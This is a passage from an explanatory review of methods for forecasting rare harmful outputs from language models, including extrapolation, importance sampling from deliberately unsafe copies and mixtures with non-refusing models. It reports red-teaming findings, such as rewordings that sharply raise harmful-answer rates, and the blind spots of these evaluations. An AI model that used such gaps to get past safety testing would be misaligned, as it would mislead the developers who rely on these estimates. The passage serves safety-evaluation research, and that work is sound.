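where the ten highest results determine C and c. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a failure (10^−9), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the figure will be one in 10,000 for 10,000 requests and about one in 460 for 100,000. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from a test in which the model never failed.

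Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote the requests, so they could compare each forecast with the result from a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 3,000. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in absolute terms was below 2 percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the results.

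The method allows for changes in the number of requests, but not in the model, the definition of failure or the source of the requests. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model. A forecast based on today's subscribers could also be wrong if the company opened the product to security professionals or connected it to email, because the new requests would come from a different distribution.

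A forecast can fail even when the source stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show mathematically that the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer error. But it can greatly underestimate risk if the test misses a rare and unusually dangerous kind of input.

In one simulated navigation task, about 0.15% of layouts were full of traps. A small test contained 0.15 of these layouts on average, so it would miss them about 86% of the time. The simulated deployment contained about three on average, so it would include at least one about 95% of the time. With a chatbot, the rare inputs might come from a few experts with a method nobody else knows.

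### Weighting answers from a less safe model

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking only one answer per request can miss most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% produced at least one harmful answer when 10,000 answers were sampled for each.

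To estimate such probabilities more cheaply, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it:

P(failure) = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over answers x from the unsafe version

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and unsafe versions, and h(x) is 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. This is the same idea as weighting deliberately chosen prompts, except that the weights apply to answers.

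Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original is on average 2,000 times less likely to give those answers. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100/(2,000 × 500), or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers. In tests on several small open models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

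The estimate holds for one exact prompt, one model and one judge. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests, each in 25 ways, without trying to get past the safeguards. These harmless-looking changes often shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one example, the most effective rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19% for Microsoft's Phi-4. A very precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model answers users who word the same request differently.

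Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both groups. New users would also bring new requests, which makes forecasting harder. The experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Extending the method to conversations would require simulating how users respond.

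In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while limiting how far the copy departs from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most easily verified setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, with training included in the comparison.

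The researchers chose these events because they could check the probabilities, and they used two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The results show that the calculation can work at very low probabilities, but they don't show that it would work for complicated harm by a leading model. Yang and colleagues also keep the input fixed, so a new user prompt requires a new estimate.

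They warn of a problem with importance sampling in general. If the altered copy almost never produces one form of the failure, the sample probably won't include it, and the weights of the failures that did appear can look stable even though the estimate is much too low.

### Measuring a failure where it is common

Another approach measures how the failure rate changes between a safer and a less safe model. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the next-word predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that rarely refuses. They measure the failure rate for several mixtures and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. If the rate is 10% when the original model makes up half of the mixture and 1% when it makes up 60%, extending the line gives a rate of one in a million for the original model alone.

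The 30-fold saving applies to a fairly modest task. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that had produced no failures in 100 tries, then predicted which would produce at least one in 100,000. Their method sorted the prompts as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many tries. This does not mean each estimated probability was equally accurate. They also say the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

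A reader's comment on their post shows how the method could fail. Suppose the original model calls users "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". As the mixture moves towards the original, the measured insults are nearly all "numbskull", so extrapolating the line gives a rate of one in a million, when the true rate of insults is 11 times as high.

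Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need fewer judged answers. They compare a model before and after it is fine-tuned to avoid a failure, then reverse and exaggerate the change until the failure is common. An initial scan without a judge helps them choose how far to go, and they then judge 1,024 answers at that point. They use the word probabilities in the failed answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate is changing, so one batch gives both the starting point and the slope of the line.

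Of 41 estimates checked against direct measurements, 37 were within a factor of three, including some for failures that occurred only a few times in 100,000 answers. All the tests used versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, and short programming tasks where the failure was insecure code.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance-sampling weights to the same answers. In one task, the amplified sample missed a form of failure, as it contained none of the insecure programs that direct testing had found. The weighted estimate was about 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was 1.3 times too high. When the amplified sample contained nearly all the relevant programs, the weighted estimates were usually better. A developer cannot tell which case applies without the direct measurements that the method is meant to avoid.

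Both methods hold the prompts, the judge and the sampling settings fixed. If users ask for different programs, or the company adds a tool that allows new kinds of failure, the old estimate no longer applies. Pernice and Aranguri suggest treating an entire red-teaming program as the test, and counting it as successful if it finds any harmful response over several turns. That would include attackers who adapt, but only those who adapt in the way the program does.

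### Known weights in tests of self-driving cars

Engineers faced a similar problem with self-driving cars. Crashes are so rare that showing a car to be safe could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) made simulated tests harder and then corrected the results for the added difficulty. The other vehicles mostly drove normally, but selected ones sometimes made dangerous moves at critical moments.

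The researchers knew how likely each move was in the test and had a model of how likely it was in ordinary traffic, so they could weight each crash accordingly. If a dangerous move occurs in half of the tests but only one in 10,000 ordinary drives, a crash that follows it counts as 0.0002 of a crash. In a simulated highway test, cars crashed in 0.32% of the harder drives and 0.000016% of the ordinary ones, about a 20,000-fold difference. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 runs with the harder drives and 190 million with ordinary driving.

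The tested car and the model of ordinary traffic have to stay fixed. If more cyclists start using the road, or other drivers learn to take advantage of cautious self-driving cars, the weights will be wrong. Researchers can check a traffic model against accident records. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, simulated traffic at a roundabout produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 on the real road.

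The driving weights account for how other people behave, whereas the language-model methods above account only for randomness in the model's answers. To weight a red-teaming campaign in the same way, a developer would need to know how likely eligible users are to try each attack and how they would respond to the model's replies. Replayed traffic provides part of this information for ordinary users, but not for attackers who adapt to the new model.
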